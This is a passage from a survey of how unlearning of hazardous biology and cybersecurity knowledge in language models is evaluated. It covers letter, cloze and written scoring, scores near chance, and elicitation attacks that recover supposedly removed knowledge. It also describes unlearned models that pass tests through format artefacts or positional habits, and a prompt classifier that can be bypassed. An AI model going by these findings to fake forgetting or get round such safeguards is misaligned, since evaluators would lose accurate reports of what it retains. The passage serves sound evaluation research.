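| Correct letter likeliest of all tokens | "The" (0.40) beats B (0.08) | Wrong |
| Text scoring, options shown | "cell wall" (−1.98) beats "chloroplast" (−2.81) | Wrong |
| Cloze scoring | "chloroplast" (−1.20) beats "cell wall" (−3.25) | Right |
| Written answer, read for a letter | "The chloroplast carries out photosynthesis." | No answer |
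| Written answer, read for content | The same sentence | Right |

The text-scoring result comes from dividing by length. As a complete answer, "chloroplast" is about three times as probable as "cell wall" (0.06 against 0.019). But when "cell wall" has just appeared in the prompt, "wall" is almost certain to follow "cell", which raises the average score per token for "cell wall". Hiding the options removes the effect.

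*UnlearningSoup* (2026), a method paper, follows the usual practice of judging forgetting on WMDP by question accuracy alone. It combines the biology and cybersecurity accuracies into one score by taking their root mean square, which adds no information about formats other than multiple choice.

### Letters the model picks and letters it writes

An RMU model's score can depend heavily on the scoring rule. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compared letter scoring with the first token the model produced. Averaged over several rewordings of the WMDP-Bio questions, only about 40% of the RMU model's replies began with one of the four letters. About 40% of those letters were correct, so the model wrote the correct letter for roughly 16% of all questions.

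Jang and colleagues nevertheless report an accuracy of about 30%, because they credit each unreadable reply with 25%, the expected result of a guess:

$$0.40 \times 0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.25 = 0.31$$

The RMU model scored about 30%, but it mostly failed to give a readable letter. An evaluator who counted unreadable replies as wrong would report about half that score from the same replies, which would make the unlearning look much stronger. A model unlearned with another method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), also scored about 30%, but it gave a readable letter 90% of the time, and most of those letters were wrong.

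Jang and colleagues found that letter scoring and written letters gave highly correlated accuracies across the methods they tested. They conclude that failures to follow the format generally don't mask knowledge that unlearned models still have. That may be right, but the 25% credit accounts for some of the agreement, because it gives a model that stops writing letters the same score as one that guesses among them. The 40% accuracy on readable replies is above chance, but it is also hard to interpret, because the questions that still get a letter may be the easier ones or the ones the method affected least.

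Feng and colleagues found a larger gap when they tried to elicit knowledge that an unlearned model had supposedly lost. On the same WMDP-Bio questions, under the same elicitation attempt, letter scoring gave 53.9% and checking the written answer gave 26.3%, a difference of about 350 of the 1,273 questions. An evaluator who saw only the first figure would conclude that most of the knowledge had survived.

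Feng and colleagues suspect that the attempt raised multiple-choice accuracy without revealing real knowledge, which would mean that 53.9% overstates how much the model retains. The 26.3% could also understate it, because a model that retains a fact but writes poorly loses points only on the written test. Although 26.3% is close to 25%, it doesn't necessarily indicate guessing. A model can score 25% by luck if it copies one of four options from the prompt, but rarely if it has to compose the answer itself. Interpreting the gap requires the base model's score under both rules, because the base model may also score lower on the written test.

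### Unlearning on questions or on plain text

The format of the data used for unlearning may also affect which tests a model fails. Feng and colleagues compared two models that had unlearned WMDP-Bio, one trained with NPO on multiple-choice questions and the other with RMU on plain text. After further attempts to elicit the knowledge, letter scores returned to about the base model's level, but cloze scores did not recover in the same way, particularly for the NPO model. The attempts also worked more readily when their material had the same format as the unlearning data.

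This is good evidence that a result in one format may not carry over to another. It is weaker evidence about why, because the two models differed in both method and data format. Separating the effects of method and data format would take four models, one for each combination.

In another test, on the first 100 questions from each WMDP subject, elicitation succeeded less often on the NPO models than on the base model when the answer was a letter, but more often when it was written text. With RMU, it succeeded less often than on the base model under both scoring rules on the subjects RMU had targeted. Letter and text attempts had different budgets, so their success rates can't be compared with each other, but models can be compared fairly under the same rule.

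### Losing the letter but not the fact

A method can lower a letter score without removing any knowledge if it breaks the link between an option's content and its letter. Suppose c_i is the weight the model gives to the content of option i, and m_ℓi is the share of that weight that it passes on to letter ℓ. The letter's probability, relative to the other three letters, is then

$$P(\ell) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} m_{\ell i}\, c_i$$

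In a model that handles the format perfectly, each option passes all its weight to its own letter. If the model gives "chloroplast" a weight of 0.85 and the other options 0.05 each, its letter, B, gets 85%. If unlearning then changes every m to one quarter, each letter gets 25% whatever the weights are, and accuracy drops to chance. The model still gives "chloroplast" a weight of 0.85, so its cloze score stays the same.

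Training on the test's own format makes this shortcut more likely. *EvoMU* (2026), which compares many candidate unlearning losses, uses the WMDP-Bio multiple-choice questions as its forget corpus and measures forgetting as the fall in accuracy on WMDP-Bio questions in the same format. Changing either the weights c or the links m can reduce a loss that penalises the correct letter, and a letter score can't distinguish the two changes. RMU trains on articles that contain no answer letters, so the model has less opportunity to learn the shortcut, although it can still react to technical words in the options.

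Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, found models that had learned to avoid the usual options. They added a fifth option, E, meaning "I don't know", to the WMDP-Bio questions. Models unlearned with NPO and related methods chose E very often, which looks like an admission of ignorance. But these models chose E at a similarly high rate when the researchers replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California.

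When the researchers shuffled the order of the five options, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7% of the time. Uniform guessing would give 20%. The model had apparently been choosing the last option because of its position rather than its content. These models also put most of their first-token probability on a few odd tokens unrelated to the question. Letter scoring still produces an answer in such a case by comparing the very small probabilities of the four answer letters.

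Ranking the options by their text removes the letters, but an option's wording may then affect its rank. *Leak@k* (2025) used this method on WMDP-Bio and added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. Avoiding the letters A to D can't explain these figures, but the fifth option is in everyday words, and a model trained to make biology text improbable might prefer any everyday sentence to four technical phrases. Repeating the test with an irrelevant sentence as the fifth option would show how much of the 94.2% has to do with not knowing.

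### A classifier that relied on the test's wording

A method can also learn to recognise test questions. Embedding-Corrupted Prompts (ECO), mentioned earlier, is a clear example because it doesn't change the model's parameters. When its classifier flags a prompt as a forget question, the software adds noise to the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens, so the model answers a garbled question.

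ECO's developers trained its first classifier on test questions instead of the forget corpus, and Thaker and colleagues found that it relied on a difference in the opening line of each standard prompt, which names the question's subject. The subject of an MMLU retain question was generally something like "college biology", while the WMDP subjects never included the word "college". The classifier separated the two groups perfectly when the line was present, but its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than random guessing, when the line was removed. The low WMDP score therefore depended on a line that the testing software supplied and that a real user would have no reason to type.

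That result applies to the first version of *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024). In a later version, Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe a new classifier. They trained it on synthetic questions made from the WMDP corpora, left out the topic line during training, and kept the real questions for evaluation. Zephyr-7B with ECO then scored 24.7% on WMDP-Bio, and its MMLU score stayed at 58.9%. After extra training on altered prompts, the classifier missed about 1% of WMDP questions that people had rephrased.

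The new classifier largely answers the objection about the topic line, but it still needs examples of what it should detect. In a test with only two chemistry questions in the training data, a version without a tuned threshold missed 27% of the forget questions. Even a perfect classifier would not remove any knowledge from the model. Liu and colleagues describe the underlying model as intact and note that anyone with access to its weights could bypass the classifier. ECO's WMDP score measures how well the classifier recognises a topic, which is useful to a company that controls access to its model, but it isn't evidence that the knowledge is gone.

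Evaluators can check for this kind of dependence by giving the base model and the unlearned model the same questions in a different template, such as one that omits the topic line or labels the options with numbers instead of letters. Gu and colleagues measured how often models chose "I don't know" under small format changes. The standard deviation across formats was 1.1 for the original model and 12.1 for the RMU model, so a result from a single template is much less informative about the RMU model.

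### Comparison with models that never learned the material

O'Brien and colleagues also compared their models trained on filtered data, which contained little of the hazardous material, with models trained on that material and then modified by circuit breaking. Like RMU, circuit breaking scrambles activations, but it pushes them away from their original direction instead of toward a random vector.

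Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did, even after the researchers removed the questions that three other models could guess. Filtering lowered cloze scores slightly more, to about chance. This is probably because a filtered model can still read and compare the options, so it benefits from cues in their wording unless the evaluator hides the options. Circuit breaking may interfere with reading the options. For an evaluator using only one format, the choice of format would have determined which method looked better.

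A further experiment supports this explanation. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet generate 1,000 multiple-choice questions from abstracts of biology papers, then included a passage containing the answer in each prompt. The filtered models did well, but the filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking still did poorly. Missing knowledge can't explain this failure, because the answer was in the prompt. A low multiple-choice score from a circuit-broken model therefore partly measures disrupted reading, though some developers may want a model that can't process such passages.

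The filtered models might instead have scored lower because filtering removed texts that contained multiple-choice questions, leaving the models with less practice at the format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues gave one unfiltered and one filtered model extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice items from MMLU's training data, after removing items that matched their list of hazardous terms. The table shows accuracy on the 868 WMDP-Bio questions that remained after they dropped the guessable ones.

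| Model | Before practice | After practice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.55% | 45.62% | +2.07 points |
| Filtered | 33.87% | 35.83% | +1.96 points |

The gap between the models was 9.7 points before practice and 9.8 points after it, so unequal practice doesn't explain the filtered model's lower score. The gains were small given each score's standard error of about 1.6 or 1.7 points. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 2.1 points for the unfiltered model and 3.2 for the filtered one. Both models had already trained on more than 28 million instruction-following documents, many of them multiple-choice, so they probably had little left to learn about the format.

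The same check would be harder to interpret for an unlearned model. If practice raised its score, the practice might have repaired the link between content and letters or brought back the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking soon stopped working when they trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text. Comparing letter and cloze scores before any further training avoids this ambiguity.

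### Which formats to report

An evaluator should run at least four tests on both the base model and the unlearned model:

- letter scoring in the standard template, along with the average total probability of the four letters;
- letter scoring in an altered template without the topic line;
- cloze scoring;
- written answers without options, with the share of unreadable replies reported separately.

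All four formats should use the same questions. For WMDP-Bio, these could be the 1,076 that O'Brien and colleagues found to make sense without their answer options. Feng and colleagues recommend this kind of table, which they call a cross-format leakage matrix. The developer should name the main format before seeing any results, because reporting only the format with the lowest score would exaggerate forgetting.

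Raw falls in accuracy aren't comparable across formats, since the base model starts from a different score in each. It helps to divide the fall by the base model's margin over guessing:

$$F = \frac{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{base}} - g}$$

Here g is the score expected from guessing, which is 25% for letter and cloze scoring and close to zero for written answers. If letter accuracy falls from 64% to 30%, F is 87%. If cloze accuracy on the same questions falls from 43% to 40%, F is 17%. The values of F below are invented to show what different kinds of disagreement would suggest.

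| Letters, standard template | Letters, altered template | Cloze | Written | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 10% | 17% | 8% | The method reacts to the test's wording |
| 87% | 85% | 17% | 8% | The link from content to letter is broken |
| 20% | 22% | 85% | 90% | The model can pick the answer from a list but not produce it |
| 87% | 85% | 85% | 90% | The knowledge is missing, or the method damaged the whole topic |

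In the first two rows, the model still has the knowledge and the standard score is misleading. A model has the knowledge if it answers correctly in any ordinary format more often than guessing and cues can explain, even if it does badly in the other formats. The third row is less clear because the options may give the answers away. The options-only test can show how often that happens. For the last row, the evaluator needs benign control questions of matched difficulty in all four formats.

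Small differences in F mean little because its standard error is large. With 1,076 questions and a base cloze score of 43%, the standard error is about 12 percentage points if the two accuracies are treated as independent. It is this large because the base model scores only 18 points above chance. An F of 17% under cloze scoring is compatible with no forgetting, but clearly different from 87%.

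## Reading a score near or below chance

Many papers treat a score of 25% on a four-option test as the mark of success. Liu and colleagues state that a successfully unlearned model should score close to random guessing. Other papers set no lower limit. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives chance as 25% but counts lower accuracy as more successful forgetting, even below chance, and Gu and colleagues interpret WMDP scores the same way. A model that scores 17% misses the target by eight points under the first rule but beats every model at 25% under the second. Neither rule describes ignorance very well, because models that never learned the material can score far above 25%.

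A developer can also aim for 25% directly. ECO, a method by Liu and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and adds noise to flagged prompts. They choose the amount of noise by minimising the gap between the model's score and a target score, which can be the score expected from random guessing on tests of this kind. If a developer tunes a method until the score reaches 25%, the score is not evidence of what the model knows.

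### From accuracy to known questions

The usual way to allow for luck is to assume that the model knows a share k of the questions and guesses uniformly on the rest. Its accuracy a is then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{a-0.25}{0.75}$$

Corrected for guessing, Zephyr-7B's score of 63.7% on WMDP-Bio implies that it knows 51.6% of the answers, or about 657 of the 1,273 questions. Its score after RMU, 31.2%, is nearly five standard errors above chance and implies that it knows 8.3%, or about 105 questions. The correction divides by 0.75, which raises the standard error from 1.3 to 1.7 points, so the range within two standard errors is about 61 to 149 questions. On a test of only 95 questions, 31.2% would be 1.4 standard errors above chance, and an evaluator could truthfully report "no significant difference from guessing" for the same model.

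This correction assumes that the model guesses at random on every question where it lacks the relevant knowledge. If g is its accuracy on those questions, the general formula is k = (a − g)/(1 − g), and the result depends heavily on g.

| Accuracy on unknown questions (g) | Known before RMU | Known after RMU |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 57% | 19% |
| 25% | 52% | 8% |
| 33% | 46% | −3% |

A model that can always rule out one implausible option has a guess rate, g, of 33%. A g below 25% is possible if the model has learned something false, or if unlearning has made it less likely to choose the right option. The same 31.2% is therefore consistent with a model that has lost all of the tested knowledge and with one that has kept a third of it. The negative value means only that 33% is too high a guess rate for this model.

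Further training may also change g. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* describes an attempt to restore WMDP-Cyber accuracy after unlearning and examines which questions responded. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions where accuracy rose, and in one of the other seven. Some of the recovered accuracy may therefore come from guessing the longest option, though 28 questions are too few to be sure.

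### What a model that never learned the topic scores

The filtered models O'Brien and colleagues trained provide the best available estimate of the ignorance floor. The table shows results for the milder of their two filters. The stricter filter gave similar results, with a score of about 40% on the full set.

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | Other 868 questions |
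|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Mildly filtered | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

Under the guessing correction, the filtered model's score corresponds to knowledge of 21.5% of the full set, or about 274 questions. That is hard to believe, since filtered models scored about chance when O'Brien and colleagues hid the options. Most of the 274 are probably questions whose answers can be guessed from the options. Even on the 868 questions that remain after the guessable ones are removed, the model's score is more than five standard errors above 25%.

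This floor could be too high or too low. The keyword list may have missed some hazardous text, although it caught 98% of such text in a test on labelled documents. Roughly half of what it flagged in such tests was harmless. A model that lacked only the hazardous material would have been trained on more ordinary biology and might score higher than 41%.

A score can also rise above the floor when a model learns nothing true. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers to make them wrong, then trained filtered models on the rewritten papers. They expected scores to fall, but they often rose. They suspect that training on biology-like text made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions. A small rise above the floor is therefore weak evidence that a model has relearned anything.

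RMU left Zephyr-7B ten points below this floor, or about 127 fewer correct answers than the filtered model. The comparison is rough because the models had different training data and Zephyr-7B started 11 points higher than the unfiltered model. But a stronger model should be at least as good at spotting cues, so Zephyr-7B's floor is probably no lower than 41%. Zephyr-7B most likely scored below the floor because RMU disrupted how it handles the answer options. Similarly, circuit breaking led to lower scores than filtering did, but only when the options were shown.

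A developer who keeps training to get from 41% down to 25% may therefore be damaging the model further and recording the damage as forgetting. A score below the floor does not show whether the model has kept or lost the knowledge.

Cybersecurity has no comparable filtered model. Easley and Farquhar's estimate of about 30% for WMDP-Cyber accounts for harmless questions but not for guessable ones. Hu and colleagues found gaps in the forget corpus, which is another reason not to expect a score of 25%, even from a method that perfectly removes what the corpus taught.

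### Four ways to reach chance without forgetting

The simplest is to give the same answer every time. A model that always picks B gets every question whose answer is B, so its accuracy equals B's share of the answer key. More generally, if the model picks letter ℓ on a share p_ℓ of the questions, without regard to their content, and ℓ is correct on a share k_ℓ, the expected accuracy is

$$A_0 = \sum_{\ell} p_\ell\, k_\ell$$

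If the answer key is 20% A, 30% B, 28% C and 22% D, a model that picks A 80% of the time, B 10%, and C and D 5% each would score 21.5%. The score would be the same whether the model had lost the knowledge or had only developed a habit of answering A.

Something like this may have happened in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (Lang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and used letter scoring. Three of the models that could no longer write coherent text scored 22.95%, 24.65% and 25.51% on MMLU. If each of the three always chose a single letter, different from the other two, these scores would equal those letters' shares of MMLU's answer key, and the fourth letter's share would be 26.89%. Counting the letters in the public key would test this.

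Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, made Llama 3.1 8B forget people with Wikipedia pages, such as the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. One method, WHP+, trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name swapped in. Afterwards the model answered "Yes" to every yes-or-no question about the targets, so it scored 100% when the true answer was yes and 0% when it was no. On an even mix of the two, it would have scored 50%, which is chance.

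Training can also bring a score near chance by breaking the link between an option and its letter, as described earlier. Sun and colleagues' method, DF-MCQ, trains the model to give every option letter the same probability on questions about the target. On a test with five options, where chance is 20%, the model scored 18.86%. The training doesn't use the correct answers, so a score near chance shows little more than that the training worked as designed. Other tests have to show whether the knowledge is gone. When Sun and colleagues made this model answer yes or no, it agreed with 78% of true statements and about 61% of false ones. The gap might be a trace of the original knowledge, but it is less than two standard errors, and there were only 23 true statements.

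A model that scores near chance can also be confidently wrong. For one pair of people, the WHP+ model scored 20.59% on the five-option test, where chance is 20%, but put 46% of its probability on a false answer from its training passages. DF-MCQ scored 22.06% on the same questions and spread its probability evenly across the options. Accuracy alone does not distinguish a model that favors a false answer from one that has no preference.

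Finally, strong results on some topics can offset very weak ones on others. On a botany test, a model that gets 70% of 250 photosynthesis questions and 10% of 750 other questions has 175 + 75 = 250 correct answers out of 1,000, or 25%. Sun and colleagues' results for WHP+ vary almost this much. Its average of 36.73% combines 18.18% on one pair of people with 71.79% on another. On the second pair, accuracy rose 23 points from the original model's 48.72% after training meant to remove the knowledge. The percentages imply a change from 19 to 28 correct answers out of 39, or about two standard errors, so the rise could be partly luck.

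### Scores below chance

Lang and colleagues used GPT-4o to help write roughly 34,000 questions on cyberattacks. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on them fell from 61.96% to 16.81% after gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set. Sampling error can't explain a score this far below chance, since even with 5,000 questions the standard error near chance would be only 0.6 points. The model still worked in general. Its MMLU score fell only from 62.2% to 59.8%, and its writing score fell from 5.62 to 3.97 on a ten-point scale.

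If the answer key is balanced, a model with no information about the right option can't systematically miss it. Suppose the model avoids the right option on a share s of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then 0.25(1 − s), so

$$s = 1 - 4a$$

A score of 16.81% implies that the model avoided the right answer on at least 33% of the questions. It must have had some information about the right answer on those questions, which is the opposite of what "lower is better" suggests. Gradient ascent could plausibly cause this, because it could make an option that resembles the forget text less probable than the false ones.

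A score below chance needn't reflect knowledge of the subject. If the longest option is correct in 46% of WMDP-Bio questions, a model that always avoided it and picked evenly among the other three would score (100 − 46)/3 = 18% without knowing any biology. Unlearning could have this effect if it makes a model avoid long technical phrases.

An uneven answer key could also explain a score below chance, because a collapsed model might always pick a letter that is rarely correct. This explanation probably matters more for Lang and colleagues' other low scores. Four more of their models scored between 9.75% and 17.56%, and all four got the minimum score for writing, which is consistent with collapse. The lowest-scoring model, Mistral 7B after NPO, also got only 17.53% on ordinary computer science questions. The explanation fits the model at 16.81% less well because that model did well on MMLU.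 Questions about computing might still make it favor one letter when other questions don't, and its accuracy on ordinary computer science questions did fall from 57% to 30%.

Smaller dips below chance may be sampling noise. Liu and colleagues report 20.6% on 628 economics questions from MMLU after ECO, which is 2.5 standard errors below 25%, and they count it as perfect unlearning. But their two main tables contain 18 such scores. If all 18 models were guessing independently, at least one score would fall that far from 25% about 18% of the time. Their lowest WMDP-Bio score, 23.2%, is only 1.5 standard errors below chance.

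### Knowledge left in single topics

To find out which parts of a subject models retain after unlearning, Lang and colleagues used cognitive diagnosis, a method from educational testing that infers a student's mastery of each topic from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They treated the base models, the unlearned models and versions saved during unlearning as the students, and took the topics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave.

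The model that scored 16.81% overall still showed proficiency in "collection", which means gathering data from a system after breaking in. This could easily go unnoticed in the overall score, because collection accounts for only about 6% of the topic labels in the test. A model that kept the base model's 62% accuracy on collection but guessed on every other topic would score only 2.2 points above chance. "Persistence", which means keeping access to a system, has more than three times as many questions, so it affects the average far more.

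Two other models had nearly the same overall accuracy, 56.27% and 57.39%, but the first model's accuracy had fallen mainly on one topic, while the second's had fallen on several.

The diagnosis needs some caution because Lang and colleagues inferred mastery in three ways, and the results don't always agree. One method had GPT-4o rate each model from 100 of its answers. GPT-4o gave the model with 16.81% accuracy a rating of 21 and the model with 56.27% accuracy a rating of 14, so the rating is hard to take seriously as a measure of retained ability. Plain accuracy for each topic is easier to interpret. The test has 2,344 questions on collection, enough for a standard error of about 0.9 points near chance.

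Lang and colleagues also built a system that checks models for leftover knowledge and unlearns it in a second round. It selects only models whose overall accuracy is well above 25%, so it skipped the model in which they had found leftover knowledge of collection.

### Checking what produced the score

An evaluator can do most of the following checks with the letter probabilities the standard test already produces. The first is to count how often the model picks each letter and compute A₀ from the formula above. If accuracy is close to A₀, the model's choices are unrelated to the right answers, even if accuracy is far from 25%.

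The next check is to ask each question four times, rotating the options so that the right answer appears once under each letter. All the models below would score 25%, but they differ in how many of the four versions of each question they get right. The figures are percentages of questions.

| Behaviour | None right | One | Two | Three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same letter | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
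| Guesses afresh each time | 32 | 42 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Always picks the same option text, at random | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Knows a quarter, avoids the right option on the rest | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The last two rows are identical, so rotation can't separate arbitrary preferences from a mixture of knowledge and avoidance. A rank table can. For each question, the evaluator averages each option's probability over the four rotations, orders the options from most to least probable, and notes where the correct one falls. These figures are invented:

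| Behaviour | Correct option ranks first | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Right option pushed just below the top | 25% | 45% | 20% | 10% |
| Knows some questions, avoids the answer on others | 25% | 5% | 10% | 60% |
| Mostly avoids the answer | 10% | 15% | 20% | 55% |

Accuracy uses only the first column, where the first three rows are the same. In the third row, the option the model ranks last is correct 60% of the time, which can't happen without information about the answer. With 1,273 questions and no information, each share would have a standard error of 1.2 points, so even a split of 25%, 31%, 26% and 18% would be clear evidence that some information remains.

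Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the letters in a single question:

$$H = -\sum_{\ell} P(\ell)\ln P(\ell)$$

With four options, the entropy of the model's answer probabilities runs from 0, when the model is certain, to ln 4, about 1.39, when all letters are equally likely. With five options the maximum is 1.61. When DF-MCQ and WHP+ both scored close to 20%, DF-MCQ had an entropy of 1.61 and WHP+ only 0.96, which shows that the WHP+ model was making confident errors. The evaluator should compute entropy for each question and then average, because averaging the probabilities first would make a model that is certain of a different letter each time look undecided. High entropy is weak evidence of unlearning for a method like DF-MCQ, which trains the model to maximise it.

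The evaluator should run these checks separately for each topic, since a rank table for the whole test can be flat when the model knows one topic and avoids the answers in another. If a table isn't flat, the last step is to rebuild it using only questions where the correct option isn't the longest. If the pattern disappears, it probably came from option length. If it remains, it is better evidence of surviving knowledge, though other cues in the wording could still explain it.

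## Asking the model to write the answer

An evaluator can have the model write an answer, as it would for a user, instead of choosing from four options, and then check whether the answer is right. After unlearning, the two methods often give different results, and either one can make the model appear to know less than the other does.

### Recognising an answer and producing one

Multiple-choice options help a model in two ways. They put the right words in the prompt, which may be enough for a model that wouldn't produce them unaided, and they let it eliminate wrong answers. A student who can't recall the word "chloroplast" may still recognize it, or may rule out the nucleus, the ribosome and the cell wall.

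A written answer requires recall, and it also requires fluency and willingness. As a rough model,

$$P(\text{right written answer}) = w \times f \times r$$

where w is the chance that the model attempts an answer, f is the chance that an attempt is readable, and r is the chance that a readable attempt is right. Under letter scoring a model can't decline and never has to form a sentence. Unlearning can therefore lower a written score through w or f while the model still has the fact.

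A model that fails a multiple-choice question may still be able to write the answer, because unlearning may have broken only the link between an option and its letter. If unlearning hasn't damaged the model's handling of multiple-choice questions in particular, a model that fails them will probably also fail to write the answers, since recognition is usually easier than recall. A model that can write "chloroplast" unaided, for example, knows enough to pick that option. Failing to write an answer doesn't show that a model would fail multiple choice, because a model that can't or won't write the answer may still recognise it.

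### Twelve methods scored on written answers

The main comparison of the two formats comes from Fan and colleagues, who applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open chat model. Each method trained for 125 steps on biosecurity texts, with Wikipedia articles as the retain set. They measured written answers with an entailment score, which works as follows:

1. The prompt gives two example questions with short answers, then the test question.
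2. The model writes an answer, such as "Plants do this in their chloroplasts."
3. A judge model receives this answer as the premise and the reference answer as the hypothesis. It decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.
4. The entailment score is the share of answers that imply the reference answer. On forget questions, a lower score means more forgetting.

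The direction of entailment matters. "Photosynthesis happens in cells" doesn't imply that it happens in chloroplasts, so the judge should reject that answer. If the premise and hypothesis were swapped, the judge would accept this vague answer.

Fan and colleagues repeated the scoring with three judges: a small entailment model, a larger one and GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model.

| Model | Small entailment model | Large entailment model | GPT-4o-mini |
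|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| ELM | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| RMU | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| IDK with a term that preserves normal answers | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

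The other four methods, three of them variants of NPO, scored 0.00 with every judge. Apart from ties, all three judges ranked the methods in the same order. The 95% intervals for the two entailment models extend at most about three points on either side, so sampling error can't explain the large gaps.

Smaller gaps between methods are less reliable. With the small entailment model as judge, DPO scores three points above RMU with latent adversarial training, and the intervals overlap. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the gap is eight points. GPT-4o-mini gave the base model's answers lower scores than the entailment model did, but gave DPO's answers slightly higher ones. DPO therefore kept 34% of the base model's score under the entailment model and 40% under GPT-4o-mini.

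Letter scoring would not have shown the difference between NPO and RMU. In a related table, Fan and colleagues report WMDP accuracies of 28% after NPO and 27% after RMU, but entailment scores of 0.02 and 0.16. NPO's entailment score is lower partly because the NPO model tends to write malformed text. The gap also depends on the base model. On Qwen2.5-14B, a larger open model, NPO scored 0.28 and RMU 0.34.

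RMU's 0.16 is a counterexample to the argument from recognition only if the model had to recall the answers. Its 27% on letters implies that it could identify about 3% of the answers without guessing, yet it apparently wrote the right answer to 16% of the questions. But the prompts probably included the options. Fan and colleagues call the answers free-form, but in the one exchange they print, the base model's written answer begins with the letter of the right option. If the options were included, a model that copied one at random would score about 0.25, and of the twelve methods only ELM scores clearly above that.

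The scores are good evidence that models with equal letter accuracy can behave very differently, but weaker evidence about how much each model can recall unaided. Hiding the options, and dropping questions that make no sense without them, would settle how much each model can recall.

### A refusing model that still picks the right option

Ronchetti (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*. Orthogonal boundary unlearning uses gradient ascent on texts about cyberattacks, but blocks changes along the main directions that the model's activations take on harmless questions from the same fields. Ronchetti tested it on 519 hazardous requests, each paired with a harmless one, and recorded whether the model complied.

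On Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, compliance with the hazardous requests fell by 91.4%, from 93 requests (17.92%) to 8 (1.54%), and the model still complied with every harmless request. Its WMDP-Cyber accuracy fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%, or about 26 fewer correct answers on 1,987 questions.

In the formula above, the method probably lowered w and left r unchanged. The base model already refused 82% of the hazardous requests. Ronchetti suggests that making technical continuations less probable shifted the model toward refusals it already tended to give, even though the training included no refusals. The results for SmolLM3-3B support this explanation. It complied with almost 99% of the hazardous requests before unlearning and still had almost no tendency to refuse afterward. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model toward refusing and doesn't erase the facts.

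Compliance also doesn't show correctness, since a model can comply and get everything wrong. Because the requests and the multiple-choice questions come from different benchmarks, some of the difference in results could come from their content rather than their format. Asking for the same facts in both formats would control for content.

### A model that stopped telling the story

Researchers first encountered this problem with a model that was supposed to have forgotten the Harry Potter novels. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich trained Llama 2 7B on passages in which generic words replaced the novels' terms. They then examined how the model continued passages about the characters, and checked that it gave low probability to words like "magic" after "Harry Potter studies".

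*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the completion test and added others. In the completion test, GPT-4 grades each short continuation from 0 to 3 for details that only someone familiar with the books would supply. A 3 earns one point and a 2 earns 0.2. The unlearned model's score was 77% below the original's.

Lynch and colleagues then wrote 1,239 trivia questions with two options each, and the unlearned model did nearly as well as the original. They suggest this is partly because the training had discouraged the model from using vocabulary from the books, and it can answer "A" or "B" without using any.

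That can't be the whole explanation, because the unlearned model also did slightly better than the original on trivia questions that required short written answers. It had apparently lost the tendency to continue the story but could still answer questions about it. Different writing tasks can therefore give different results. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators anticipate the range of tasks a model will be used for, including open-ended generation. For hazardous knowledge, an evaluator might ask for an explanation, a summary and a correction of a faulty passage, all about the same fact.

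### One answer or many

Most evaluations collect one answer per question by greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most likely next token. Deployed chatbots usually sample instead, choosing each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same question can get different answers. A fact missing from the greedy answer may still appear in some sampled answers.

Suppose an unlearned model's greedy answer to the photosynthesis question is "the ribosome". A greedy test would count the fact as forgotten. The evaluator then samples 200 answers, and six of them say "the chloroplast". The estimated chance that any single answer is right is 3%. For someone who asks k times, what matters is the chance that at least one answer is right. If c of n sampled answers are right, *Leak@k* estimates that chance as

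$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

This is the share of all possible selections of k answers that include at least one right answer. With n = 200 and c = 6, the share is 27% for k = 10 and 83% for k = 50.

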